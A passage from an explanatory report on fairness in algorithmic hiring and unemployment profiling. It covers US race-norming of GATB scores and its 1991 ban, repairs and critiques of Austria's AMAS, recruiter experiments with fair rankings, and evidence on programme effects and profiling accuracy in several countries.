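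Some methods adjust decisions after training, without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues set a different threshold for each group, such as 0.5 for one and 0.4 for another, so that the true positive rates match. To make the false positive rates match as well, the rule may have to decide some cases near the threshold at random. This method is convenient for an employer that buys a finished tool, since setting the thresholds requires only past scores, outcomes and group membership. But whoever applies the thresholds must know each new candidate's group. For a ranked list, the equivalent is to rank each group separately and then merge the lists to give the desired mix near the top.

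Testing after a repair should cover more than the measure the maker set out to satisfy. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues at the staffing firm ManpowerGroup used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates, then added details that signalled traits such as sex, age or disability. They ranked the versions against five job descriptions and applied nine measures. Changes in scores and in who stayed near the top were within tolerance, but results were borderline on measures of how far candidates moved and how good the ranking was. One of the borderline results came from the neutral résumés, so such a result isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

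### Test scores converted within racial groups

The US Employment Service adjusted jobseekers' test scores by group on a large scale long before machine learning. The service, part of the Labor Department, supports state-run offices that refer jobseekers to employers. In the 1980s it promoted a new way of using its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). According to the National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program*, jobseekers took the test in group sessions and the local office filed their scores. When an employer had a vacancy, staff searched the file from the highest score down, giving veterans priority, and called people in. By 1989, 40 states had introduced the system in at least one office.

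Gottfredson reports in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that Black jobseekers scored about one standard deviation lower on the GATB than white jobseekers, and Hispanic jobseekers about half a standard deviation lower. If offices had referred people by raw score, they would have sent employers few Black or Hispanic jobseekers. The Employment Service therefore gave offices separate conversion tables for Black, Hispanic and all other jobseekers, which turned each raw score into a percentile within the person's own group. In one family of jobs, a Black jobseeker with a raw score of 283 and a white jobseeker with 327 both received a percentile score of 70, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*.

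Employers saw the converted score but not the person's group, and many jobseekers did not know about the conversion. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a critical magazine article, describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant he had done better than 49% of test-takers nationwide, but the percentile compared him only with his own group.

The Justice Department objected in 1986 that this discriminated against everyone else. The two departments agreed to stop expanding the system until a National Academy of Sciences committee had studied it. In its 1989 report, the committee illustrated the conflict between fairness measures with data on 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who had taken the GATB and been rated by their supervisors.

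| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Rated good by supervisors (base rate) | 78% | 36% |
| Good workers who passed the test (true positive rate) | 85% | 50% |
| Poor workers who passed (false positive rate) | 45% | 17% |
| People who passed and were good workers (precision) | 87% | 62% |

The test was too generous to Black carpenters when judged by precision, but much too harsh when judged by true positive rates, since it would have screened out half of the good ones. The sample was small, the pass marks were arbitrary and supervisors' ratings can be biased, but the example clearly shows the choice between the two measures. The committee gave priority to the capable workers whom the test would reject. It argued that the test's weakness as a predictor should not do the most harm to groups already burdened by discrimination, and recommended that score adjustments continue.

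It also proposed a formula that ties the adjustment to how well the test predicts performance:

points added = (1 − r²) × m

where m is the difference between the two groups' average scores and r the correlation between test score and job performance. A perfect test has r = 1 and needs no adjustment. With the committee's estimate of 0.3 for the GATB, the formula closes 91% of the gap, so in practice it differed little from full conversion within groups.

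The committee estimated that using converted scores would make the test only slightly less accurate at predicting job performance. An office that referred 20% of white jobseekers would refer only 4% of Black jobseekers if it ranked by raw score, but 20% if it used converted scores. The correlation between score and job performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. In a less favourable version, in which the test overestimates Black workers' performance, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee noted that such a drop matters more when an employer has 10 or 20 viable candidates for each opening.

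Gottfredson, an opponent of the practice, objected that the committee had presented a political choice between error rates as a scientific finding. She simulated an adjustment for the carpenters that would raise the Black true positive rate to the white one. Six more good Black carpenters would pass, but so would twelve more poor ones, and precision among Black carpenters would fall from 62% to 45%. She also pointed out that adjusting everyone's score in a group mostly helps its higher scorers, while the argument for doing so is based on capable people with low scores. Each extra referral also displaces somebody with a higher raw score, a loss that the committee left out of its calculations.

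She is right that the choice is political, but ranking by raw score is just as political, because it puts predicted performance ahead of equal chances for capable workers. Her simulation does show a real drawback, though in a sample of only 45 Black carpenters.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Gottfredson writes that the bill's sponsors, who were already denying that it would lead to quotas, accepted the ban under public pressure. The Los Angeles Times reported that year, in *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*, that the Labor Department had suspended the conversions before the Act passed.

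### What the ban leaves open

The ban applies to choosing or referring people for jobs and promotions. Under the U.S. Code (2011), an employer may not adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results of" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a scoring tool counts as such a test, the ban rules out the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues propose, at least for those traits. It would probably also rule out merging separate rankings for men and women. The ban does not cover age or disability, but other laws restrict how employers treat people on those grounds.

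Repairs made before or during training are harder to classify. The maker uses race or sex to build the model, but the finished model applies one rule and one threshold to every candidate. An employer could argue that it has altered no one's results. A rejected candidate could reply that the maker chose the weights because of race, which amounts to altering results. The wording of the ban doesn't settle the question. Makers face less legal risk if they look for criteria or targets that produce smaller gaps without using group membership, as Li and colleagues' exploring model did.

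After 1991, some test specialists turned to banding, which treats scores as equal if the difference between them could be due to measurement error. Gottfredson calculates that for one common test a band would be 0.96 standard deviations wide, about the same as the gap between the average scores of Black and white test-takers. But she writes that only one form of banding substantially removes the difference in selection rates, and it does so by choosing minority candidates first within the band.

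US employers can measure a gap between racial groups quite freely, but the law bans the most direct way of closing it. The ban does not apply in Austria, where AMAS openly used sex as a criterion.

### Repairing AMAS

Achterhold and colleagues tested AMAS on 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014 and answered a survey of young jobseekers. They linked the answers to employment records and rebuilt the version of AMAS for young adults from coefficients that AMS had published. AMAS would not have put anyone under 25 in the low group, so the model only had to predict the short-term target and separate the high group from the medium group, which would have received more help.

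The researchers tested the rebuilt model on the 30% of jobseekers they had set aside, and it misclassified about a third of them. Half of the people it placed in the high group missed the target, compared with the 27% reported in AMS's documentation. It identified only 15% of those who reached the target. Only about a third of the test group reached it, so a rule that put everyone in the medium group would have been correct about as often.

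Most of the errors would have cost AMS money without harming jobseekers, because they put people who soon found work in the group with full access to help. The harmful error was placing someone in the high group who then found no work. It affected 7% of those who missed the target, nearly all of them women. The false positive rate was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the published figures imply that the model placed about 21% of women and 2% of men in the high group.

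The young-adult version of AMAS added points for being a woman, though it deducted more from mothers, and a higher score meant less help. The best-known complaint about AMAS was the opposite, that it deducted points for being a woman. Young women in the data found work more often than young men, by 9 percentage points. The gap in the share the model placed in the high group was more than twice as large, at 19 percentage points. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that the women may have been taking more short-term jobs, in which case early success would be a poor reason to withhold training.

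The researchers then tried repairs on the rebuilt AMAS and on a logistic regression of their own, which they trained on the same data.

| Model | Classified correctly | False positive rate | Share in high group, women minus men | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS, rebuilt | 67% | 7% | 19 points | 19 points |
| AMAS with thresholds adjusted by sex | 64% | 11% | 2 points | 4 points |
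| New regression | 69% | 13% | 30 points | 23 points |
| New regression, reweighted data | 66% | 11% | 10 points | 9 points |
| New regression, records recoded to hide sex | 64% | 19% | 9 points | 6 points |
| New regression, constrained training | 66% | 13% | 12 points | 0 points |
| New regression, thresholds adjusted by sex | 65% | 17% | 3 points | 3 points |

Reweighting counted each woman who had found work as 0.85 of a case and each man who had found work as 1.15. This cut the gap between the shares of women and men placed in the high group from 30 percentage points to 10. Adjusting thresholds by sex brought women and men closest together on most measures, and constrained training removed the gap in false positive rates.

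Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most repairs improved fairness with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was modest, but accuracy is a poor measure here because putting everyone in the medium group would be just as accurate. The false positive rate is more informative. Adjusting AMAS's thresholds raised it from 7% to 11%, so more people who needed help would have missed out. If the test group had the same mix of men and women as in the researchers' reweighting figures, women's rate fell from about 19% to 14% and men's rose from almost nothing to about 10%, so the gap narrowed mostly because of more mistakes about men.

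The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the test group had only about 200 people, and AMAS put roughly 20 of them in the high group. The records also reflect help that caseworkers had already given, so they don't show how people would have managed without it. The study looked only at sex, and the researchers could not tell which individuals the repairs had moved. Its evidence is enough to show that repairs can shrink a measured gap, and that a maker should check who gains and who loses when they do.

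### Whether recruiters follow a fairer ranking

A score adjusted to meet a fairness measure usually goes to a recruiter, who may ignore it. Fabris, Rus and colleagues recruited 142 online workers in Europe to shortlist invented candidates for ten jobs (*Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*). Participants saw 10 or 20 profiles and chose one or three. The researchers gave half the candidates European names and the other half names from countries such as Morocco, Pakistan or Nigeria, and designed the two groups to be equally qualified.

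Each participant worked with three kinds of ranking. One ordered candidates by their fit for the job, as rated by other online workers who couldn't see names, employers or schools. The other two ranked European and non-European candidates separately, then merged the lists from the top, filling each place from the favoured group with a probability of 80%.

| Ranking | Shortfall in non-European candidates' chance of being shortlisted | Shortfall where participants relied heavily on rank |
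|---|---|---|
| By rated fit | 12% | 19% |
| Favouring European candidates | 22% | 41% |
| Favouring non-European candidates | 1% | 2% |

The ranking by fit gave the two groups nearly equal visibility, but participants still shortlisted European candidates more often. Shortlists were equal only when the ranking was heavily tilted towards non-European candidates. Where participants relied less on rank, the order made little difference, and shortlists were close to equal under either tilted ranking.

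The overall gap in shortlisting came from half of the non-European candidates. This half had studied and worked abroad and described their experience in less common terms, and participants shortlisted 12% of them, against 17% of European candidates. They had also received slightly lower ratings for fit, probably because of their wording, so some of the gap may reflect how well their profiles seemed to match the job description. The other half had European schools and employers and differed from European candidates only in their names. Participants shortlisted 18% of them, so a re-ranking that moved up everyone with a non-European name would have helped many people who were at no disadvantage with these participants.

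Fabris and colleagues also watched 12 people with recruiting experience do a shorter version of the task. Most read from the top down, and some used the first strong candidate as a benchmark for the rest. Four looked for people who already lived near the job, and one worried that relocation was costly and risky, concerns that ranking a candidate higher doesn't remove.

The main experiment used online workers instead of professional recruiters, and its tilted rankings were cruder than those a vendor would normally use. Two earlier studies that Fabris and colleagues cite were more encouraging. One found that fairer re-ranking on LinkedIn improved fairness measures without hurting the business, and the other that re-ranking could help minority candidates get selected. The new results are consistent with both, since re-ranking did reduce the gap, but they show that a vendor can't assume equal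 visibility will lead to equal shortlists.

The researchers recommend that employers measure whom recruiters choose, and that software show full profiles from the start but reveal names later. Participants took 22% of their choices from the bottom half of the list when they had to click to see a candidate's details, and 27% when the details were already open.

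## The case against ranking people by prediction

Correcting a score changes who ranks near the top, but someone still ranks at the bottom because of a prediction. Some critics reject decisions based on such predictions, whichever fairness measure the tool meets.

### Unemployment as a personal trait

Allhutter and colleagues based their case against AMAS on press reports, slides, technical papers and official reports from December 2017 to August 2019. They analysed eight documents closely, including the developer's two papers, a Court of Auditors report, a labour ministry policy paper and AMS's answers to outside inquiries. They examined how institutions described and justified the system, not whether each statement was true. AMS was still testing AMAS, so they couldn't study how caseworkers would use it in full operation. Their study is good evidence of the reasoning behind AMAS but weaker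 evidence of how it would have affected jobseekers.

Their central claim is that AMAS presented unemployment as a trait of the jobseeker rather than of the labour market. Even the regional labour market, the one input that doesn't describe the person, depends on where they live. Yet the weights come from the records of hundreds of thousands of people and largely reflect how employers hire. The illustrative model from 2018 gave women a weight of −0.14, which in the logistic formula lowers a 50% chance to about 46.5%. That weight partly measures how employers treat women, but AMAS would have shown it as a deduction from each woman's score.

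Jobseekers could do little about most of the criteria. They had some control over how many support programmes they attended, but this depended on AMS offering them a place. AMAS could also put someone in the low group on their first day out of work.

A forecast, like a doctor's prognosis, doesn't have to assign blame. Allhutter and colleagues themselves note that other countries use profiling to direct more help to people with poor forecasts, which suggests that the harm depends mostly on what an agency does with a low score. But the criticism of AMAS is still fair, because AMS chose to leave out data on how employers recruit.

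### Objective scores and tight budgets

AMS told the equal treatment ombud that it aimed for the greatest possible objectivity, meaning forecasts that match people's real chances. According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences, Johannes Kopf of the AMS board said the system took account of reality but "logically it cannot discriminate itself".

Allhutter and colleagues reply that political goals shaped the system from the start. The number of registered jobseekers rose from just under 250,000 in 2011 to about 350,000 in 2017, while the AMS budget stagnated. The Court of Auditors described AMAS as an efficiency project, and by 2019 the ministry expected it to save staff and money. On this reasoning, training someone unlikely to find work is a poor investment.

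The accuracy figures also involved choices. The developer's first paper reported only precision, which doesn't show how many people a model wrongly leaves out of the high group. Suppose that 30 of 100 jobseekers will soon find work. A model that puts 30 people in the high group, 24 of them correctly, has a precision of 80% and misses six of those who will find work. A model that puts only ten people there, eight of them correctly, has the same precision but misses 22.

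Allhutter and colleagues show that "objective" was a poor description of AMAS, because its targets and thresholds came from officials trying to save money. None of this shows that the forecasts were wrong. An agency with a limited budget has to decide who gets the expensive courses, and a written threshold at least lets outsiders see how it decides. The researchers could criticise AMAS in such detail partly because AMS and its developer had documented so much.

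### Seven objections to deciding by prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader case against predictive optimization, which it defines as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes keyword filters, because a person writes the rule. It also excludes models that copy recruiters' past decisions. It fits pymetrics only loosely, because pymetrics' models learn who resembles current employees and are never trained on later outcomes.

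The researchers went through 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They examined eight of these in detail, including HireVue's hiring tools, and raised the same seven objections to each.

| Objection | Example from hiring |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The best individual sellers may be rude to customers and colleagues |
| The target may not be what matters | Sales or length of stay stand in for good work |
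| Past cases may differ from the people scored | The model learns from employees, who are not typical of applicants |
| People's futures are hard to predict | HireVue's published accuracy values start at 0.68, on a scale where a coin toss gets 0.5 |
| Adjusting a model doesn't remove the causes of gaps between groups | A tool can pass the four-fifths rule while the causes of unequal scores persist |
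| People can't effectively contest the result | Candidates don't learn the criteria |
| People adapt to the score | Candidates fill their résumés with words from the job description |

In HireVue's case, the researchers had concrete evidence for three of the seven objections: the past cases were unrepresentative, candidates had no way to contest a result, and candidates adapted to the tool. Their evidence for the other four was partial or circumstantial.

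They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer shows how the system avoids these flaws. This presumption is not a ban. It is stronger when the decision is serious, when a public body makes it, and when people have no alternative. A rejected candidate can usually apply to another firm, though this helps less if that firm uses the same tool. A jobseeker in Austria has only one public employment service, so the argument is stronger against AMAS than against one employer's test.

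### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

Suppose that a training course would raise one jobseeker's chance of finding lasting work from 20% to 40%, and another's from 50% to 52%. Under rules like those of AMAS, which use the chances without the course, the first person would be in the low group and the second in the medium group, so the agency would offer the expensive course to the second. But the programme effect, the difference that the course makes, is 20 percentage points for the first person and 2 for the second, and the score does not include this effect.

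AMS justified its plan partly by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for people in the high and low groups. But the scores did not measure programme effects, and later research suggests that AMAS would have misdirected support.

Wang and colleagues are answering Kleinberg and others, who argued that many decisions require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying it won't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions are so simple. Their argument is convincing for job support, where the purpose is to change the outcome. It is less convincing for hiring, because an employer mainly wants to know how a candidate would do if hired, and a model can try to predict that.

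Decisions based on a forecast can also make it come true. If an agency withholds training from people with low scores, fewer of them may find work, and the model will look accurate. Allhutter and colleagues note that AMS also faces the opposite problem, because successful help for the low group would make its forecasts look worse.

The obvious alternative is to predict programme effects. Wang and colleagues accept that statistical methods for this exist, but say that they need further assumptions or data and can require waiting years for results. These are real difficulties, but a public employment service is better placed than most organisations to handle them, since it already records who attended which programme and who later found work. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) review research on linking predictions to decisions about how to intervene. Even with a good estimate of programme effects,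 the agency would still have to decide whether to help those who would gain most or those whose prospects are worst.

### Appealing against a forecast

Wang and colleagues say that people can contest a decision only if they receive an explanation, can see the data and details of the model, and have someone to review their case. Providing these safeguards takes staff time, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. None of the eight systems they studied seemed to provide enough of them. As an example of what can happen without such safeguards, they describe the Dutch welfare scandal, in which authorities using an automated system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud.

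A forecast is harder to appeal than an accusation. A parent accused of fraud can show that she did nothing wrong. The electrical technician in AMS's training slides could have corrected an error in his employment record, but he couldn't have disproved his 36% chance of finding lasting work, because a 36% chance is consistent with both finding it and not finding it. Apart from that correction, he could only have argued that he differed from people with similar records in some way that the model did not include, such as motivation.

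Allhutter and colleagues found no formal procedure in the AMAS documents for demanding a justification. AMS did expect caseworkers to tell jobseekers which factors had most influenced the result, and to change the group where necessary. Under Poland's since-abolished profiling system, caseworkers hardly ever changed a jobseeker's group. The Austrian Academy of Sciences recommended giving jobseekers rights of access and objection.

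Human decisions are often no easier to contest. A rejected candidate rarely learns why a recruiter preferred somebody else, and a published list of weights would give them more to argue with than a recruiter's hunch. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest simple models with institutional oversight as one option. An organisation that paid for explanations and appeals could meet much of this objection. But Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that developers and their customers tend to resist such protections because of the cost. He also describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors occur, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

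### Judging a person by a group

Many people also feel that candidates should be judged as individuals, however accurate the statistics about people like them. Hinsch (2022), in *Differences That Make a Difference*, gives the example of an ambitious young woman whom an employer passes over because more women than men leave careers for family reasons. She might object, "Don't judge me by my group!" The US Supreme Court has similarly said that discrimination law protects "persons, not groups" and requires employers to treat people as individuals (Shin, 2016).

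Computer scientists use "individual fairness" to mean that similar people should get similar results. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that this contradicts the legal idea of individual justice, despite the similar name. A tool can give two people with identical records the same result without considering either person's circumstances.

Hinsch, a philosopher, replies that all judgements about people rest on generalisation. We call a judge fair because her past judgements were fair and we expect people to keep behaving much as they have. A diploma is useful evidence only because people who hold one tend to know certain things. Hinsch argues that if nobody may judge a candidate by what is true of similar people, it is hard to explain why anyone may judge her by her own past.

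He does accept that it is unfair to act on a statistical profile if the decision-maker knows, or could easily find out, that it is wrong about this person. He takes this limit from Aristotle's idea of equity, the virtue of making exceptions where a general rule gives the wrong answer. In a later article, *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) attributes much of the problem to judging people on too little information. But he acknowledges that more information would not entirely solve it for the young woman. Even if the employer considered her education and career, her sex would still count against her as long as women left such careers more often than men.

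In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) agree that people rely on averages too, but argue that software repeats its mistakes quickly and that it is hard to foresee whom it will misjudge. They therefore argue that a decision-maker should take care to check whether a person is an exception before applying a rule. How much care is needed depends on the possible harm. When that harm is high, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until there is good reason to think otherwise. As precedent, they cite a 1976 Supreme Court decision against mandatory death sentences, which required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime.

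Hinsch is right that nobody can judge people without generalising, so the objection fails against statistics in general, but it is stronger against particular criteria. A work test at least gives candidates a chance to do well, which a jobseeker who loses points for her age never gets. Hinsch's reply does not refute Cen and Raghavan's proposal either, but that proposal is a standard for using scores and gives no reason to abandon them.

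### Choosing without a score

An employer with thousands of applications for one position still has to decide which to consider, so defenders of scoring can fairly ask what would replace it. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. An employer who uses one admits how little anyone can predict and gives every qualified person a chance, but loses whatever a good test could have added, such as the longer job tenure that Autor and Scarborough found.

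They also suggest using broad, published categories, as US authorities did when they gave scarce Covid-19 vaccines first to groups such as healthcare workers and older people. These categories are also generalisations, and officials chose the ones based on age because age predicts the risk of death. But people could understand the rules, argue about them and work out when their turn would come. Officials could also reward healthcare workers for the risks they had taken, a reason unrelated to prediction. A public employment service could similarly guarantee training to everyone who has been out of work for a year.

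Narayanan questions whether budgets are as fixed as these arguments assume. Building a model costs money, and under some conditions an agency does more good by spending that money on extra places, even if it then identifies the neediest people slightly less well. This comparison is useful to a public employment service but not to an employer with one vacancy.

Refusing to predict also leaves more decisions to recruiters and caseworkers, who generalise too, usually without writing down how. Hinsch notes that software is, at least in principle, easier to monitor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and Narayanan says that traditional interviews don't work very well either. AMS claimed that its caseworkers rated jobseekers' chances lower than the software did. Allhutter and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers may simply have been more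 cautious. Such caution would benefit jobseekers in a country that gives extra help to people with poor prospects, but under AMAS it could have deprived them of support.

### If the predictions were perfect

If AMAS always predicted correctly who would find work under current policies, several objections to it would disappear. There would be no exceptions to protect, no wrong forecasts to appeal against, and no conflict between equal precision and equal error rates. Much of Wang and colleagues' case would no longer apply either, because they deliberately argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. More realistic improvements, such as more representative past cases, would weaken these objections without removing them.

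Even with a perfect forecast, AMS would still have to decide what to do. If the forecast showed that no employer would hire a particular 55-year-old woman, AMS could give up on her, retrain her or put pressure on employers. Allhutter and colleagues' criticism would therefore still apply, since correctly predicting discrimination is no reason to give less help to the people who face it. In hiring, perfect scores could make one problem worse, because every employer with the same kind of job would rank the same people last.

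Narayanan also has an objection that doesn't depend on errors. He thinks it demeans candidates to make them perform for a machine and guess what it scores highly, and he notes that employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid work in places like shops and call centres. Better tests could avoid some of the indignity by leaving out tasks with no obvious link to the job, such as deciding when to pop a virtual balloon. Candidates may also mind less than he expects. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, although human recruiters still made the decision.

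## Whether scores predict the right thing, and how well

Candidate scores usually predict a stand-in for good work. For example, Li and colleagues' models predict job offers, and pymetrics looks for people who play games the way current staff do.

Each substitution weakens the link to good work. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with supervisors' ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with how well people work. If the score is related to good work only through the ratings, its correlation with good work is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

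A jobseeker's profiling score mostly reflects their chances of finding work without a programme, because few jobseekers attend any given one. The score does not measure how much a programme would improve those chances, so an agency can use it to allocate help only if it knows how programme effects vary with them. AMS assumed that the effects were largest for people with medium chances.

### Who gained from Austrian programmes

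Eppel and colleagues tested this assumption on the groups they had recreated for 2014 to 2017. Caseworkers assigned programmes without AMAS in those years, so its scores didn't influence who got help.

They studied four expensive programmes that AMS planned to concentrate on the medium group. In external training, AMS pays outside providers to run courses, some of which lead to recognised qualifications. Course subsidies cover up to the full cost of courses that jobseekers find on the open market. Wage subsidies pay private employers part of the cost of hiring people who are long-term unemployed or likely to become so. Direct job creation provides temporary jobs in public or non-profit enterprises, usually for up to a year.

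People who enter a programme may differ from those who don't, so simply comparing their later employment would be misleading. For each month, the researchers estimated every eligible person's probability of entering a programme, using their age, education, health, region, 15 years of employment history and many other facts. They matched each participant with up to four people who had a similar probability and had been unemployed for a similar time, but who entered no programme that month. The estimated programme effect is the difference in later employment between participants and their matches. The data covered a full five years only for people who entered in 2014, so the main results are for three years.

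| Programme | Medium group in unsubsidised work: participants and matches | Effect | Low group in unsubsidised work: participants and matches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External training | 50.5% and 46.0% | +4.5 points | 23.8% and 21.5% | +2.3 points |
| Course subsidy | 53.9% and 48.3% | +5.7 points | 27.6% and 21.1% | +6.5 points |
| Direct job creation | 43.1% and 38.7% | +4.4 points | 24.0% and 18.4% | +5.6 points |
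| Wage subsidy, matches from all unemployed | 66.1% and 47.8% | +18.3 points | 49.0% and 25.1% | +23.9 points |
| Wage subsidy, matches who started an unsubsidised job | 66.1% and 65.2% | +1.0 point | 49.0% and 49.0% | 0.0 points |

The sorting separated people with better and worse prospects. Among people matched with external-training participants, 46% of the medium group were in unsubsidised work three years later, compared with 21.5% of the low group. But this difference is little evidence of who gains from help. Both employment programmes, wage subsidies and job creation, had larger estimated effects in the low group, as did course subsidies. Eppel and colleagues conclude that moving money from the low group to the medium group would not have produced the efficiency gains AMS wanted.

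Judging by the published standard errors, the differences between the low and medium groups in the effects of job creation and course subsidies could be due to chance. The difference for wage subsidies is much larger, but it depends on how many subsidised workers would have found a job anyway. Matching them with all unemployed people assumes that every subsidised job exists because of the subsidy, while matching them with people who started ordinary jobs in the same month assumes that none does. The researchers cite an older Austrian estimate that about half of the jobs would have existed anyway. That would put the effect at about 12 percentage points in the low group and 10 in the medium group. If the share is the same in both groups, the low group gains more unless employers would have filled over 85% of the jobs without a subsidy.

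External training is the exception. For every hundred places, four or five more people from the medium group would be in work after three years, but only about two more from the low group. The proportional increases are similar, at 9.9% and 10.8%, but an agency with limited places should care more about how many extra people find work. Training was also the most widely used of the four programmes, so AMS's plan could have brought some gains there, but almost three-quarters of the people in training already came from the medium group.

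Eppel and colleagues didn't compare the cost of a programme place across the groups, or compare the programmes with the cheaper outside counselling that AMS planned for the low group. Matching can't account for facts missing from the records, such as motivation. The results still contradict AMS's claim that expensive programmes do little for people with low chances. Results also varied widely within each group, which the researchers take as a sign that three groups are too few for deciding who should get which programme.

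### Predicting the effect of help

Kentucky required people who were predicted to stay on benefits for a long time to use reemployment services. In *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) found in a randomized experiment that this requirement shortened the time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks and raised later earnings by over $1,050. Most of the effect came from people who left benefits early, which suggests that many responded to the obligation rather than to the services.

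Predicted time on benefits is a good way to choose participants only if people with longer predictions gain more from the programme. Black and colleagues found little evidence that they did, according to Eppel and colleagues' review. The programme worked on average, but the score didn't identify the people it helped most.

An agency could instead estimate the effects of its programmes. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, simulated this with Swiss records from 2003. They trained their risk model on half of about 64,000 jobseekers and ran the simulation on the other half. For each person in the simulation, they estimated the risk of staying unemployed for a year under each of six programmes and under no programme.

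In the Swiss study, vocational and computer courses reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. The increase doesn't necessarily contradict the Austrian findings on job creation, because people have less time to look for work while they are in a programme, and the Swiss study followed them for only a year.

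The researchers then compared two ways of deciding who gets a place first. The Flemish-style policy started with the people at highest risk. The Austrian-style policy started with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, then placed everyone else in random order. In one version, each person got whichever programme with places left was most effective for them, and in another they got one at random.

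| Policy, with each person in the best available programme | Long-term unemployed | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish-style, existing number of places | 38.6% | 3.2 points |
| Austrian-style, existing number of places | 38.6% | 3.4 points |
| Flemish-style, five times as many places | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Austrian-style, five times as many places | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

Putting the highest-risk jobseekers last did not improve efficiency, and the gap between women and men was slightly larger. The choice of programme made more difference. Compared with assigning jobseekers to programmes at random, assigning them to the best available ones reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points with the existing number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many.

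These gains are probably optimistic. The simulation used the same estimates to choose programmes and to calculate the results, without allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. It also assumed that a programme would work equally well with five times as many participants, although graduates of a larger programme might compete for the same jobs. Still, there is room for improvement. The researchers cite studies from Switzerland, Belgium and Germany in which existing assignments to programmes did no better than chance.

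Zezulka and Genin also tested whether a score that meets a fairness measure leads to fairer outcomes. In the original data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 points. Under the Flemish-style policy with the best available programmes and existing places, an unconstrained score reduced the gap to 3.2 points. A score constrained towards equal true positive rates widened it to 4.1 points.

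The constraint had this effect because it made women's predicted risks more like men's. Women were in fact at higher risk, so the constrained score gave them fewer of the effective places. Where a high score brings help, members of a disadvantaged group may benefit more from accurate scores than from scores made more equal across groups.

### How accurate the forecasts are

To help decide which jobseekers to contact first, the Flemish public employment service uses a model that predicts who will be unemployed for more than six months. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) compares three ways of labelling about a third of new jobseekers as high-risk: the statistical model, a simple rule and a lottery. The model was more accurate than either alternative.

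However, Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, found that the model wrongly labelled migrants, disabled people and older jobseekers as high-risk more often than other jobseekers, and that this imbalance was greater than under a simple rule. A higher threshold reduced the imbalance. Whether these errors do any harm depends on whether an early call from a caseworker brings support or checks on how hard someone is looking for work.

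Germany mainly relies on caseworkers' judgement, but in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) used the country's administrative records to train four kinds of model on spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They tested the models on 89,710 spells from 2016, using 157 facts about people's backgrounds, work histories and last jobs, but not sex or nationality.

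When the models flagged the 10% of spells with the highest risk, all four classified about 84–85% of spells correctly. A model that flagged none would have been right 87% of the time, because only 12.8% of spells were long-term, meaning they lasted more than a year. The results for flagged spells are more useful than overall accuracy. In the best model, 37% of flagged spells became long-term, about three times the average rate, but these made up only 29% of all long-term spells. Flagging the top 25% instead raised this share to 58%, while the share of flagged spells that became long-term fell to 30%.

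Models with the same accuracy can also flag different people. At the 25% cutoff, penalised logistic regression, which limits the size of the weights, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each found 56.5% of long-term spells with the same precision. But the regression flagged non-Germans 9 percentage points less often than Germans, and the random forest flagged them 13 points less often. Results for the most accurate model show that the choice of whom to prioritise mattered even more.

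| Spells flagged | Share flagged, non-Germans minus Germans | Share flagged, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 10% of risk | −6 points | +3 points |
| Highest 25% of risk | −12 points | +7 points |
| Middle 50% of risk | +23 points | −3 points |
| Spells that were really long-term | −2 points | +1 point |

An agency that switched from targeting high-risk jobseekers to targeting medium-risk ones, as AMS planned to do, would therefore shift help from Germans to non-Germans even if the scores stayed the same.

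These models are about as accurate as other profiling systems. Kern and colleagues report that systems in various countries classify between 60% and 86% of people correctly, and Achterhold and colleagues found that AMAS misclassified about a third of young jobseekers. Evidence is mixed on whether software predicts better than people. Kern and colleagues cite Swedish and Swiss research in which models predicted long-term unemployment much better than people did. Eppel and colleagues cite a later comparison of forecasts by models, caseworkers and jobseekers themselves, in which none was consistently best and combining all three looked most promising.

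### Better forecasts or more places

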